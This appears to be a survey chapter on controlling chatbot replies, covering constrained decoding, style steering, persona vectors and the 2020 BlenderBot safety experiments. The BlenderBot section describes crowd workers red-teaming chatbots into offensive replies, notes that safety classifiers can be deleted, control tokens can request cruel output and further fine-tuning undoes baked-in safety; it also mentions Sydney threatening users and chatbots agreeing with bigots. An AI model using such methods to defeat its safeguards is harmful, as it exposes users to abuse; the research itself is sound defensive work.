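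A fixed list of replies does not work for a weather assistant, which must combine places, dates and temperatures in more ways than anyone could write down. Balakrishnan, Rao and colleagues (2019) at Facebook tried a looser constraint in *Constrained Decoding for Neural NLG from Compositional Representations in Task-Oriented Dialogue*. Their network received a plan of what to say and had to express all of it and nothing else.

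The plan is a tree. In one example, the top of the tree is a contrast, and under it are two statements, that the town of Parker will have no snow and that heavy rain is very likely today. The team trained the network on human-written replies in which annotators had put labelled brackets around the words for each part of the plan, so it learned to write the brackets too. During beam search, a program checked each bracket against the plan. It rejected an opening bracket if the plan had no such item at that point or if the network had already used it. It rejected a closing bracket until the network had covered everything the plan placed inside. Users would see the reply without the brackets.

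Human judges marked each reply correct or incorrect by comparing it with reference replies. The table gives the percentage of incorrect replies for weather reports and for restaurant descriptions. The harder cases mostly involved contrasts, justifications or new combinations of facts.

| Method | Weather, all | Weather, harder | Restaurants, all | Restaurants, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of facts | 22.9% | 21.0% | 36.2% | 69.1% |
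| Tree, no constraint | 12.4% | 14.0% | 16.2% | 45.7% |
| Tree with constraint | 8.2% | 6.6% | 14.1% | 33.9% |

Training on trees brought most of the improvement across all cases, and the constraint helped most on the harder ones. The restaurant figures probably overstate the errors, because the team produced the restaurant trees automatically. In 22 of the 35 cases where the tree check and the judges disagreed, the tree lacked information that was in the reference reply.

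Errors remained under the constraint because the program checked only the brackets, not the English words. The network sometimes mentioned a fact that was not in the plan and left out the bracket that would have marked it. If it wrote "and it will be windy" without a bracket, the program did not reject the phrase. Older systems that build sentences from a grammar cannot make this error, but someone has to write the grammar by hand.

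The constraint also caused a new kind of failure. For about 1.5% of the weather cases, the network produced no valid reply, usually because it got stuck repeating itself, as in "will be be be". Balakrishnan and colleagues suspected that blocking tokens had forced the network into a position it could not recover from. They left these cases out of the scores for every method. Counting them as errors would raise the constrained network's error rate on all weather cases from 8.2% to about 9.6%.

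### Grammars for code and data

A current chatbot that books a flight has to pass the order to other software, which will reject it if a single bracket is missing. Developers can prevent such mistakes with a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are well formed. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), a parser examines the text so far and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next. The decoder sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and chooses among those that remain. This works with any network and any decoding method, but the developer needs access to the probabilities, so in 2023 it could not be used with services such as OpenAI's.

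Constrained decoding is now common. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, list two masking tools, XGrammar and Outlines, available in widely used software for running language models. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports speeds close to unconstrained decoding for Java, Go, Python and JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs.

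A grammar can ensure that the flight order contains a valid date, but not that the date is the one the customer asked for. The guarantee also depends on the software that enforces the grammar. The developers of a masking tool called GreatGramma reported in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) that other tools often crashed or produced incorrect outputs.

### Why blocking tokens distorts the result

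Even a correctly enforced rule can change which of the permitted outputs a network tends to produce. For example, a network might begin a two-word reply with A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. The rule allows any word after B but only one word after A, and that word has a probability of 0.01.

One way to apply the rule is to let the network write complete replies and throw away those that break it. Of all the replies it writes, 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% start with A and are allowed, and 0.1 × 1 = 10% start with B and are allowed. Among the survivors, the share that start with A is

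0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1) ≈ 8%

Statisticians call this conditioning on the reply being allowed. It removes the forbidden replies and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

Step-by-step blocking and conditioning both always produce an allowed reply, but blocking starts with A 90% of the time and conditioning only 8%. Either first word can lead to an allowed reply, so step-by-step blocking rules out neither. After A, it blocks the continuations that the network would have chosen 99% of the time, which leaves only one. In a chatbot, A might be a hostile opening that nearly always leads to an insult. Blocking the insult would then produce a hostile opening with an odd ending nine times out of ten.

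To match conditioning, the decoder has to multiply each token's probability by a second number, c:

P(next token | reply is allowed) ∝ p(next token) × c

Here c is the probability that the network, generating without constraints from that token onward, would produce an allowed reply. It is 0.01 after A and 1 after B. Blocking in effect treats c as 1 wherever it is above zero. Computing c exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is impossible for all but very short text.

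Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the distortion on a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. When they asked Mixtral, an open language model, for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, its output did so about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the 16 five-digit strings that start with 1. Eight of those 16 end in 1, so the model could have satisfied both the request and the grammar. But with step-by-step blocking, only about 30% of its strings ended in 1. About half the time it started with 0, and from there it could only write 00000.

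Smart Reply mostly avoided this distortion because it compared complete replies using the network's original probabilities. A search that kept only one partial reply would follow A and never reach B. Keeping more partial replies (a wider beam) makes that kind of mistake less likely.

Conditioning keeps the relative probabilities the network assigns to the allowed replies, so the quality of the output still depends on those probabilities. If a network trained on Reddit tends to agree with bigots, and the rule permits both "I agree" and "I disagree", even perfect conditioning preserves that tendency.

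### Remedies and their costs

Throwing away forbidden replies is the simplest exact method. In the two-word example, the network would have to generate about nine replies for each one it could keep. If only one reply in a million were allowed, it would have to generate about a million. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that there is no limit on how many replies the system may have to reject before finding an allowed one.

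Park and colleagues proposed ASAp, which improves its estimates of c with every output. It starts with ordinary blocking. After each output, it calculates how much probability it blocked along the way and lowers c for that path. In the two-word example, a single output that starts with A is enough. Because the program blocked 99% of the probability after A, it sets c to 0.01 and from then on chooses A about 8% of the time. In longer texts, the blocked tokens may be dozens of steps away on millions of different paths, and the program gets information only about paths it has tried.

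Park and colleagues proved that ASAp eventually reaches exact conditioning, but in their experiments it often approached it slowly. They generated 2,000 outputs for each of 36 problems with Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. On one problem, which required a short text-editing program, 1,588 of ASAp's outputs were correct, compared with 12 for blocking. On another, ASAp had 69 correct outputs and blocking had 363. ASAp gave correct answers 38% more often than blocking on problems about binary numbers, but 73% less often on the text-editing problems that both methods could solve. On some problems, its outputs were barely closer to exact conditioning after 2,000 attempts.

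Özgü and colleagues later timed both methods on similar problems. Blocking took an average of 2.97 seconds per output and ASAp took 16.62 seconds. They stopped ASAp after 100 outputs per grammar, when it was further from exact conditioning than blocking was on 11 of 14 grammars. With a full grammar for database queries, ASAp needed about 84 minutes to produce one output.

Their own method, SHIM, does most of its computation in advance. The model writes 1,000 unconstrained outputs, and a program records the parser's state at each token and whether the finished output was valid. A small statistical model then learns to estimate c from the parser's state and the next token. The fastest version that used the parser's state took 2.52 seconds per output, slightly less than blocking, probably because it avoided long forced endings. On average, SHIM's distance from exact conditioning was a fifth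 to a quarter of blocking's. Results were mixed in a small test with four database queries, and blocking came closest to exact conditioning on one of them. Özgü and colleagues measured distance and speed, so it is unclear whether SHIM's outputs are correct more often.

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, kept ten drafts at once. Their program extends each draft by one token under the blocking rule, then multiplies the draft's weight by the share of probability that the rule left unblocked. It occasionally replaces low-weight drafts with copies of high-weight ones. In the two-word example, nine of the ten drafts would typically start with A and one with B. After the second word, each A draft has a weight of 0.01 and the B draft has a weight of 1. The A drafts together hold 0.09 of a total of 1.09, or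 about 8%, which matches exact conditioning. But there is a 35% chance that all ten drafts start with A, in which case reweighting cannot recover B.

The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run on every possible next token. For database queries, the program checked whether each column the model named belonged to the table it was querying. A check can be anything that scores a partial text, so a chatbot's designers could use a safety classifier, a separate model that labels messages acceptable or unacceptable. The checks in the experiments rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token. Writing ten drafts also takes more computation than writing one. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) developed the earlier method that Loula's team extended, and in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* they put the computation it needs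 close to that of beam search.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on database queries was 53.1% without constraints, 55.9% with blocking and 62.0% with the full method. On a task that required turning a description of a goal into formal code, the figures were 6.3%, 8.6% and 41.9%. That large gain relied heavily on a check that simulated a plan already known to be correct and tested whether the model's answer fitted the result. Few deployed systems would have such a plan.

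Correcting the distortion helped less than the extra checks did. It never reduced accuracy, but any gains were modest. Loula and colleagues suggest that blocking may do less damage in code and queries than in ordinary prose, where Lew and colleagues had seen stronger effects. Chatbots reply in ordinary prose, so the correction might help them more than it helped in these tasks, but none of the teams led by Park, Özgü and Loula tested their methods on conversation.

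## Steering style and topic during generation: the PersonaChat and plug-and-play experiments

A program has no exact test for whether a reply is dull, gloomy or off topic, as it does for whether a reply is on a list or missing a bracket. Designers also usually want only a certain amount of such qualities. Researchers therefore tried a softer kind of control, which makes replies with a chosen attribute more likely but still lets the network write anything.

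### Four attributes of small talk

*What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) compared two such methods on PersonaChat, a collection of about 9,000 conversations between pairs of crowd workers. Each worker received a few made-up traits, such as "I'm left handed", and the two got to know each other over six to eight turns. The researchers trained a small network on 2.5 million pairs of Twitter messages and replies, then on PersonaChat, and generated replies with beam search.

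In small talk, the network repeated itself, asked generic questions and often failed to respond to what its partner had just said. About 47% of the two-word sequences in its replies had already appeared in its own earlier replies, compared with 5% for people. The team controlled four attributes: repetition, specificity (how rare the words are), relatedness (how close the reply is in meaning to the partner's last message) and question-asking. A designer chose one setting for a whole conversation, such as questions in 70% of replies, and the network determined which replies contained questions.

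### Conditional training

In conditional training, a program first labels every reply in the training data with a value z for the attribute. The network then trains on the usual objective, with z as an extra input:

loss = −(1/T) Σ_t log p(token t | conversation so far, z, tokens before t)

Here T is the number of tokens in the reply. After training, designers choose z themselves. The control tokens that Baheti and colleagues tried on DialoGPT work the same way.

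To control question-asking, the team gave each training example a value of z from 0 to 10, so that a fraction z/10 of the examples with each value contained a question mark. The network asked a question in 1.4% of its replies at z = 0 and in 97.7% at z = 10. The method failed to control repetition, because a network can only learn a label from examples of the labeled behavior, and people in PersonaChat seldom repeated themselves badly. It also had little success with relatedness, which depends on comparing two messages.

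### Weighted decoding

Weighted decoding leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the score of each possible next word w during the search:

score(w) = score of the reply so far + log p(w | conversation, reply so far) + Σ_i λ_i f_i(w)

Each f_i is a feature of the word, and λ_i is a weight that designers choose. To reduce repetition, designers can set f to 1 if the word would complete a two-word sequence that the system has already used, and to 0 otherwise. A weight of −3.5 multiplies that word's probability by e^−3.5, or about 0.03. A weight of minus infinity blocks the word, so constrained decoding is the extreme case of this method.

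For specificity, f measures a word's rarity on a scale from 0 to 1. A weight of 4 raises the probability of a word with rarity 0.9 by a factor of e^3.2, about 25, relative to a word with rarity 0.1. At a weight of 10 the factor is about 3,000, which overrides most of what the network has learned about which words belong together. At that weight, the system replied to someone studying law with nonsense beginning "Oh wow! Merna jean isa paino". Conditional training at a high setting gave "That sounds like a rewarding career!", which is conventional but makes sense.

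The features must also describe single words, so when the team penalised question words to reduce questions, it also discouraged statements such as "I'm learning how to knit".

Controls can interfere with each other. After the team added repetition control, the highest question setting produced questions in only 79.7% of replies, because the control penalized phrases the system had already used, and many questions contain "do you" or "what is". Applying one of the repetition penalties only when ranking finished replies brought the rate back to 99.5%, with somewhat more repetition.

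### What improved the conversations

More than 100 crowd workers tested each of 28 configurations. Each worker chatted for six turns and then answered questions about the conversation. The table gives scores from 1 to 4, adjusted for how generously each worker scored. Every controlled system in the table includes repetition control.

| System | Enjoyable | Makes sense | Seems human |
|---|---|---|---|
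| No control | 2.29 | 3.35 | 1.71 |
| Repetition control only | 2.82 | 3.58 | 2.40 |
| Questions in 66% of replies | 2.99 | 3.47 | 2.35 |
| Specificity, weight 4 | 2.96 | 3.54 | 2.44 |
| Specificity, weight 8 | 2.39 | 2.87 | 1.80 |
| Relatedness, weight 5 | 2.83 | 3.41 | 2.40 |
| Another person | 3.04 | 3.68 | 3.35 |

Most of the improvement came from reducing repetition. Workers also enjoyed a partner that asked questions in 66% of its replies, more than twice the rate of people in the data. Relatedness control did not help. The system with a relatedness weight of 5 also had extra repetition rules, and with those rules alone it scored 2.97 for enjoyment and 3.70 for making sense. The team suspects that the more responsive version made more mistakes because it used rarer words.

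The best system matched the enjoyment score of the winner of a 2018 competition on the same task, though the winner had learned from about 12 times as much data. In a later account of the work, See cautioned that this comparison is rough. She also suspected that people paid to chat are not very engaging, which would make the human score easy to reach. Because beam search is a major cause of repetition, a system that used sampling might have gained less from controlling it.

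### Steering with a classifier's gradient

See's team could compute all four attributes with simple formulas, but mood and topic need a trained classifier. In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) used such classifiers to steer the medium-sized DialoGPT with PPLM (plug-and-play language model), a 2019 method that needs no retraining of the network and no conversations labelled by mood or topic. The team trained its classifiers on movie reviews for positive and negative mood, on news articles for business, sport and technology, and on single sentences from dialogues for questions.

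The classifiers read DialoGPT's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally on the way to its next-token probabilities. As DialoGPT writes, it stores activations H for the text so far. PPLM adds a correction ΔH, which starts at zero. Before each new token, it calculates the gradient g, the direction of change that most quickly raises the classifier's log probability of the desired attribute a, and takes a step that way:

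ΔH ← ΔH + α g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

The step size is α, and γ controls how much the gradient's length affects the step. PPLM repeats the step several times and then draws a token from the altered network. A penalty for moving far from the original probabilities helps keep the text fluent.

When the steps were too large or too many, the replies were no longer fluent. Fewer settings produced fluent negative replies than fluent positive ones. Madotto and colleagues think DialoGPT favoured positive replies because Microsoft had filtered toxic threads out of its training data. If so, designers have less room to steer a model against a tendency in its training data than with it.

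The larger problem was speed, because PPLM has to run several forward and backward passes through the network for every token. On one graphics card, this took 148.5 seconds per token, so a 20-token reply would take about 50 minutes.

### Adapters

The team's solution was to run PPLM in advance. It generated steered replies to about 880 conversation openings and trained a set of adapters on the results for each attribute. An adapter is a small module that sits on top of a layer of the network and adds a correction to the layer's output x:

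adapter(x) = x + ReLU(LN(x) W₁) W₂

LN rescales the numbers in x, W₁ compresses them into a shorter list, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and W₂ expands the list back to its original length. Training changes only the adapters, which add less than 1.5% to the number of parameters for each attribute. It uses the ordinary imitation objective, but the replies to imitate come from a steered model instead of people. After training, generation takes 0.123 seconds per token, or about 2.5 seconds for the 20-token reply.

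The adapters also gave stronger control than PPLM itself. A separate classifier found the intended attribute in 70.0% of their replies, compared with 49.5% for PPLM. Perplexity, which the team measured with GPT-2 as a rough test of fluency, was 39.6 for plain DialoGPT, 45.9 with PPLM and 41.6 with adapters. Human judges ranked the adapters first for showing the attribute, and their judgments of how human the replies seemed did not differ significantly between the methods. All the systems generated ten candidates and kept the one the attribute classifier rated highest, so some of the control came from this selection.

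The adapters relied on a narrow vocabulary. Negative replies were full of "horrible", "terrible" and "worst", and sometimes repeated a word, as in "so so bad". When a user described putting up Christmas lights, the negative version replied, "That sounds like the absolute most boring thing. EVER." Business was a difficult topic because its typical words, such as "car" and "store", also appear in conversations about other topics.

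### From six attributes to 217 styles

Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue*, tested PPLM and control tokens with many more options, using the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot and 217 styles, including "Curious", "Scholarly" and "Cowardly". The only conversations with style labels were about images, which the network could not take as input, so the team trained a classifier on those conversations and used it to label four collections of ordinary ones. The classifier picked the right style only 13% of the time, though random guessing would have been right 0.5% of the time.

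With two styles, positive and negative, a classifier recognised the requested style in 76.7% of PPLM's outputs and 82.2% of those from the network with control tokens. With 217 styles, the figures fell to 1.7% and 7.1%, and PPLM took 45.6 seconds to generate text that the other network produced in 1.7 seconds. PPLM still has advantages when there are few styles, because designers can adjust its strength during generation and steer away from a style as well as towards one.

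People then chatted with a version of BlenderBot trained with style tokens on three-quarters of its examples, and guessed its style from five choices. They were right 34.9% of the time when the model was given a token and 18.2% when it was not, so the styles were noticeable, although most guesses were still wrong. The token lowered the rating for seeming human from 4.10 to 3.77 out of 5, but did not significantly change ratings for empathy, relevance or engagement.

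### Phrases and source documents

Designers may care more about a system's topic than its tone. In *A Controllable Model of Grounded Response Generation*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2020) gave a network the conversation, one or more control phrases, and the sentences containing those phrases from a web page. One test conversation began with a comment about Japanese scientists naming the element nihonium. The network's reply called the periodic table a great legacy in chemistry when the control phrase was "periodic table", and expressed curiosity about producing elements artificially when the phrase was "artificially".

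The network learned from 390,000 Reddit replies to use the phrases, a method Wu and colleagues call "soft semantic control". They compared the network with a system that received the phrases only during decoding, when a search procedure forced them into the reply. Judges found the trained network's reply more relevant in 69.8% of pairs and the forced one in 16.1%. The comparison somewhat favours the trained network, because the other system received parts of the web page that nobody had matched to the phrases. In both cases the phrases came from the real human reply, which gave away part of the answer. Still, the result suggests a trade-off. Forcing a phrase guarantees that it appears, but often in an awkward place, while a trained network writes better replies but may leave the phrase out.

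In *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021), Rashkin and colleagues wanted a system that would state only what its source document supports. They trained networks on conversations in which one crowd worker had Wikipedia passages to draw on. These workers also chatted, and 44% of their replies were in the first person. Only 23% were classified by a model as following from the passage. The team labelled each reply with three control tokens: whether it avoided words such as "I", how many of its words came from the passage, and whether the classifier labelled it as following from the passage.

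With all three controls at their most faithful setting, the same classifier classified 89% of replies as following from the passage, up from 45%. Drawing new replies until one passed all three tests, up to a fixed number of attempts, raised the share to 94%. Human raters also found the controlled replies more faithful and objective, but slightly less relevant. Training only on the 12,000 examples that passed the tests did almost as well on the automatic measures, at 92%, but a network trained that way has only one style.

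The failures show that a reply can satisfy the labels and still be bad. A user who complained of having no sense of balance received a fact about unicycles and mountain biking. Another asked whether the boxer George Foreman had invented the grill he promoted. The passage named a different inventor, but the controlled system answered, "yes, he did it by michael boehm of batavia, illinois".

### Why steering does not forbid a reply

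All of these methods depend on someone defining an attribute and supplying labels, word features or a classifier for it. They then approximate, more or less closely, a simple rule of probability:

p(reply | attribute) ∝ p(reply) × p(attribute | reply)

Conditioning on a grammar has the same form, but there the second factor is zero for every forbidden reply. A classifier's estimate is almost never zero. In the made-up case from the start, 16% of replies to a message were abusive. Suppose designers steer towards politeness, and the classifier gives the abusive replies a 0.01 chance of being polite and the others 0.9. The abusive share falls to

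(0.16 × 0.01) / (0.16 × 0.01 + 0.84 × 0.9) ≈ 0.2%

That is a large improvement, but a system that sends a million such replies a day would still send about 2,000 abusive ones. If the unwanted replies are courteous agreement with a bigot, the classifier may give them 0.9 as well, and their share would stay at 16%. The calculation also assumes ordinary users, and none of these experiments included people who were trying to defeat the controls.

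### Steering activations since 2025

The behaviour of current chatbots can still shift in unintended ways. *Persona vectors* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, gives two examples: Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and threatened users in 2023, and xAI's Grok, which briefly identified as "MechaHitler". The paper proposes a method that, like PPLM, acts on activations.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the calculation. Starting from a description of a trait in ordinary language, an automatic procedure collects the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it does not. The persona vector v is the difference between the two averages:

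v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

During generation, developers add a multiple of this vector to the activations h:

h ← h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. PPLM computes a new direction for every token, which takes repeated passes through the network. A persona vector is fixed in advance, so steering with it takes one addition. Developers also no longer need a labelled dataset, though they still have to think of the trait and describe it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic tested the method on open models including Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with traits including evil, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily).

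Developers can also use the vectors to monitor a chatbot without steering it. *Persona vectors* reports that the vectors track changes in the assistant's persona during use. Monitoring could help developers notice side effects of retraining, such as DialoGPT agreeing more with offensive comments after training on safe replies.

The formula suggests that steering could have side effects, because the vector contains everything that differs, on average, between the two sets of activations. If a model's sycophantic answers also tend to be its warmer ones, subtracting the vector will make it colder too. A large α may also push the activations outside the range that the network can turn into sensible text, much as large weights did in the PersonaChat experiments. Developers who combine several vectors also have to check for interference between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*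 describes later work that built ten vectors, one for each end of the five standard dimensions of personality, and found that they could be added to control several traits at once.

### Roles in spoken conversation

Spoken dialogue has features to control that written chat lacks, such as the voice and the timing of interruptions. Full-duplex speech models listen and talk at the same time, but most have given designers little control over their behavior. *F-Actor* (2026) introduces one that follows instructions about its voice, the topic, who speaks first, and how it interrupts or makes small listening noises such as "mm-hm". To keep training affordable for a university, the team trained only the language model on 2,000 hours of data and left the part that processes sound unchanged.

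*PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) controls the role with a written prompt and the voice with a short recording. This is conditional training again, with a description of a job in place of the number z. Recorded human conversations rarely come with such descriptions, so the team trained on synthetic ones, using language models to write the prompts and dialogues and speech software to voice them. Roy and colleagues report that, in tests that included several customer service roles, PersonaPlex kept to its role better, responded faster and sounded more natural than other duplex models and systems that combine a language model with separate speech components.

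Training on matched prompts and conversations should give a role prompt more influence than BlenderBot's persona sentences had. But a bank that tells such a model to read a legal warning before giving any balance still cannot be sure that the model will always do so.

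## Filters, cleaned data and retrained models compared: the BlenderBot experiments of 2020

Unlike the steering experiments, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) tested chatbots against attackers. The Facebook team paid crowd workers to provoke chatbots into offensive replies and used the resulting conversations to test safer versions of BlenderBot. They tried word lists, safety classifiers, cleaned training data, control tokens and a new kind of retraining. They also asked which versions people would still want to talk to, since a chatbot that dodges every message is inoffensive but useless.

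### How the team measured safety and appeal

The base model was the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot, trained first on Reddit comments and then on polite conversations between crowd workers. For a quick automatic measure, the team had a system reply to 2,000 conversations from Reddit and 2,000 from ConvAI2, a later version of PersonaChat, and used an older safety classifier to label the replies. They did not use this measure for systems with their own classifier, because such a system would get a perfect score if the two classifiers were the same, and otherwise its score would mostly reflect how similar they were.

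In the harder test, crowd workers held 14-turn conversations with a chatbot and tried to get it to say something offensive. They marked each reply as safe or unsafe, and three other people checked the marks. This produced 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive. The chatbots wrote a third of the offensive messages and the workers wrote the rest.

For the test, the team set aside 180 conversations, cut each one short and had every system write the next reply. Three judges rated each reply as acceptable, or estimated that under 10%, under 50% or over 50% of people would find it unsafe. The acceptable rates below count only the first of these four ratings, so a reply that one person in twenty might find unsafe counts as a failure.

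To measure appeal, the team had people chat normally with each system. Other crowd workers then read one of these conversations and one with plain BlenderBot, and chose which speaker they would rather have a long conversation with.

The workers got better at the attacks with practice. Many started with profanity, which existing classifiers catch easily. The team then revised the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive subjects, and the chatbots gave more unsafe replies even though the workers wrote fewer unsafe messages. The odds of an unsafe reply also rose by about 15% with each message in a conversation, which the team attributes to workers gradually finding the particular chatbot's weak points.

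### What BlenderBot had copied

On the automatic measure, the models' replies largely reflected their training data. The older classifier flagged 16.5% of the replies that people had written on Reddit and 19.3% of those from a model trained only on Reddit. The figure fell to 10.0% for BlenderBot, which had been trained further on the crowd workers' conversations. In the politer ConvAI2 conversations, the classifier flagged 3.9% of human replies, 8.1% of the Reddit model's and 1.8% of BlenderBot's. The Reddit model therefore still produced some Reddit-like language in polite conversations, and the further training removed most of it.

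BlenderBot did no better than the Reddit model against attackers. It gave an acceptable reply in 55.0% of the adversarial conversations, compared with 57.2% for the Reddit model, a difference of four replies out of 180. In one conversation, a worker wrote that old people are gross and BlenderBot agreed, showing the same tendency to agree with offensive comments that Baheti and colleagues measured on Reddit threads.

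### Blocking words

The easiest remedy was to stop the beam search from producing any word or phrase on a blocklist. The team tried one list from Facebook's own dialogue software and one from Carnegie Mellon University. The share of replies to Reddit conversations that were flagged fell from 10.0% to 9.1% with the first list and to 7.9% with the second.

The word lists missed most of the offensive replies. Even before blocking, only 1.7% of BlenderBot's replies contained a word from Facebook's list. The team concluded that the models still produced offensive replies using permitted words, and did not pursue word blocking further.

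### Adding a classifier

A two-stage system leaves the dialogue model unchanged and adds a safety classifier. The classifier checks each user message and each candidate reply from the model. If it flags either, the system sends a substitute reply, which becomes part of the model's input for later replies.

The team considered two kinds of substitute. One was a canned reply beginning "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say". The other changed the subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics picked at random. For example, the worker who insulted old people received an offer to talk about the musician Gary Numan. Readers disliked the canned reply, choosing plain BlenderBot 60% of the time over a version that had learned to give it. They chose plain BlenderBot 54% of the time over a version that had learned to change the subject, a preference that could be due to chance, so the team used changes of subject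 from then on.

The classifier's training data contained about 150,000 Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, 8,000 offensive remarks written for dialogue research and 16,000 examples that crowd workers wrote to fool an earlier classifier. With this filter, the share of acceptable replies in the adversarial test rose from 55.0% to 87.2%.

All of those examples were single messages between people. The team then added the new adversarial conversations to the training data and let the classifier read earlier messages as context, which raised the rate again, to 94.4%. On a test set of adversarial messages, the classifier's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of its flags that are correct, rose from 61.0 to 80.8. Most of that gain came from the new training data rather than the added context, since a version that trained on the same conversations but read only one message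 at a time scored 78.3.

A filter for offensive language does not catch bad medical advice or clumsy remarks about religion. To catch these, the team trained a topic classifier on Reddit communities devoted to politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sexual content. It overlapped very little with the safety classifier, which flagged under 10% of a set of messages on these subjects. The topic classifier caught 71% of the messages about medical advice but only 32% of those about sex and relationships. Adding it to the best safety classifier raised the share of acceptable replies from 94.4% to 96.6%.

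### Baking safety into the model

Someone who downloads a two-stage system can delete the classifier and keep the chatbot. Running two models also takes more computation than running one. The team therefore proposed baked-in safety, which uses the classifier only during training. If the classifier flags a reply in the training data or the message before it, a program replaces the reply with a change of subject. The model then trains on the usual imitation objective. In one example from Reddit, the first person calls someone ugly and the second answers "So are you!" In the altered data, the second person suggests talking about paddleboarding.

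This keeps the hostile message in the data and gives the model an acceptable reply to imitate. The table compares the results with those of the filters. The third column gives the share of readers who preferred the system to plain BlenderBot, and the last gives the share of its replies that changed the subject in ordinary conversation.

| System | Acceptable under attack | Preferred to plain BlenderBot | Changes of subject |
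|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BlenderBot | 55.0% | – | – |
| Standard safety classifier | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Topic classifier only | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
| Standard safety and topic classifiers | 92.2% | 50% | 8.0% |
| Classifier trained on attacks | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| Classifier trained on attacks, and topic classifier | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |
| Baked-in safety, added by fine-tuning | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |
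| The same, with labels from a second classifier | 78.3% | 49% | 0.5% |
| Baked-in safety, trained from scratch | 68.3% | 45% | 0.0% |

Baked-in safety removed about half of BlenderBot's failures and the standard classifier removed nearly three-quarters, although the version at 75.6% had been trained on labels from that classifier. Only the topic classifier on its own made the chatbot reliably less appealing to readers. Adding the safety classifier eliminated this reliable drop in appeal, even though the system changed the subject just as often, and the team could not explain why. The appeal scores are probably too noisy to distinguish between the other systems.

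Baked-in safety had looked much better on the automatic measure. The share of replies to Reddit conversations that the classifier flagged fell from 10.0% to 0.9%, but 66.1% of the replies were now changes of subject. If the classifier never flagged those, it flagged about 2.7% of the other replies. The model trained from scratch had the lowest rate, 0.1%, because it changed the subject in 97.2% of its replies. In polite ConvAI2 conversations, it changed the subject in only 0.4% of its replies. The adversarial conversations were often polite on the surface, which may be why this model answered so many of them as if nothing were wrong.

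Designers could adjust the balance by training the model on more or fewer of the altered examples. At the lowest setting, BlenderBot changed the subject in 0.2% of replies to Reddit conversations, and the classifier flagged 7.5% of replies. At a middle setting, the figures were 29.3% and 3.3%. No setting produced a model that stayed on the subject in most of these conversations and hardly ever offended. Changing the setting also required retraining the model.

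Further training could also undo baked-in safety. The classifier flagged 0.05% of replies from a smaller model, with 400 million parameters, that had baked-in safety in its initial training. After the team trained this model further on ordinary crowd-worker conversations, the rate rose to 13.2%, not far below the 15.9% for a model with no safety training. The crowd workers' conversations were harmless, but training on them rewarded the model for answering. When the team mixed many altered examples into the second stage, the rate fell to 0.2%.

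### Cleaning the data and adding control tokens

The team also tried removing unsafe material before training. Because training from scratch is expensive, they did this with 400-million-parameter models. For one model, they dropped every example in which the classifier flagged the reply or the preceding messages, which left 70% of the data. For the other, they dropped all posts by any author who had more than 12% of their posts flagged, which left 30%.

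Removing individual examples cut flagged replies from 15.9% to 5.8%, while removing authors cut them only to 11.1%, even though removing examples discarded less than half as much data. Many of the flagged comments came from people who seldom wrote such things, so a rule aimed at frequent offenders missed them. Neither method made the model worse at predicting polite conversation. After further training on the crowd workers' conversations, the two versions produced flagged replies at about the same rate, 6.8% and 6.4%.

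A model trained on cleaned data could still give offensive replies, because the classifier used for cleaning will have missed some examples and because the model had seen few hostile messages from which to learn how to respond. The Facebook team noted that its models often copy words from the user's message, so a model that has never seen an insult may repeat it. The team therefore expected these models to do poorly against attackers, but did not run the adversarial test on them.

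Control tokens also helped in ordinary conversation but not in hostile conversation. The team trained another 400-million-parameter model with a style label on each example. With no style requested, the classifier flagged 16.1% of its replies to Reddit conversations. The token "calm" reduced this to 3.8% and "safe" to 6.1%, while "cruel" raised it to 85.9%. In the adversarial test, the calm version gave acceptable replies 60.0% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the version with no style and 21.1% for the hostile version. If a company releases the model publicly, anyone who can set the token can also request cruel replies.

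A token used to request replies without gendered words produced the same pattern of results. It cut flagged replies from 10.0% to 5.3%, probably because offensive remarks on Reddit are so often about men or women as such, but left the adversarial result at 55.6%.

### How far to trust the adversarial test

The best two systems, at 94.4% and 96.6%, differ by four replies across 180 conversations. Their 95% confidence intervals are about 90% to 97% and 93% to 98%, so the test does not show that the topic classifier helped. The standard classifier and the one trained on attacks differ by 13 replies, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

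The test favours the classifier trained on attacks, because its training examples came from the same task, the same kind of crowd worker and the same chatbots as the test conversations. People outside the study may attack a chatbot in other ways.

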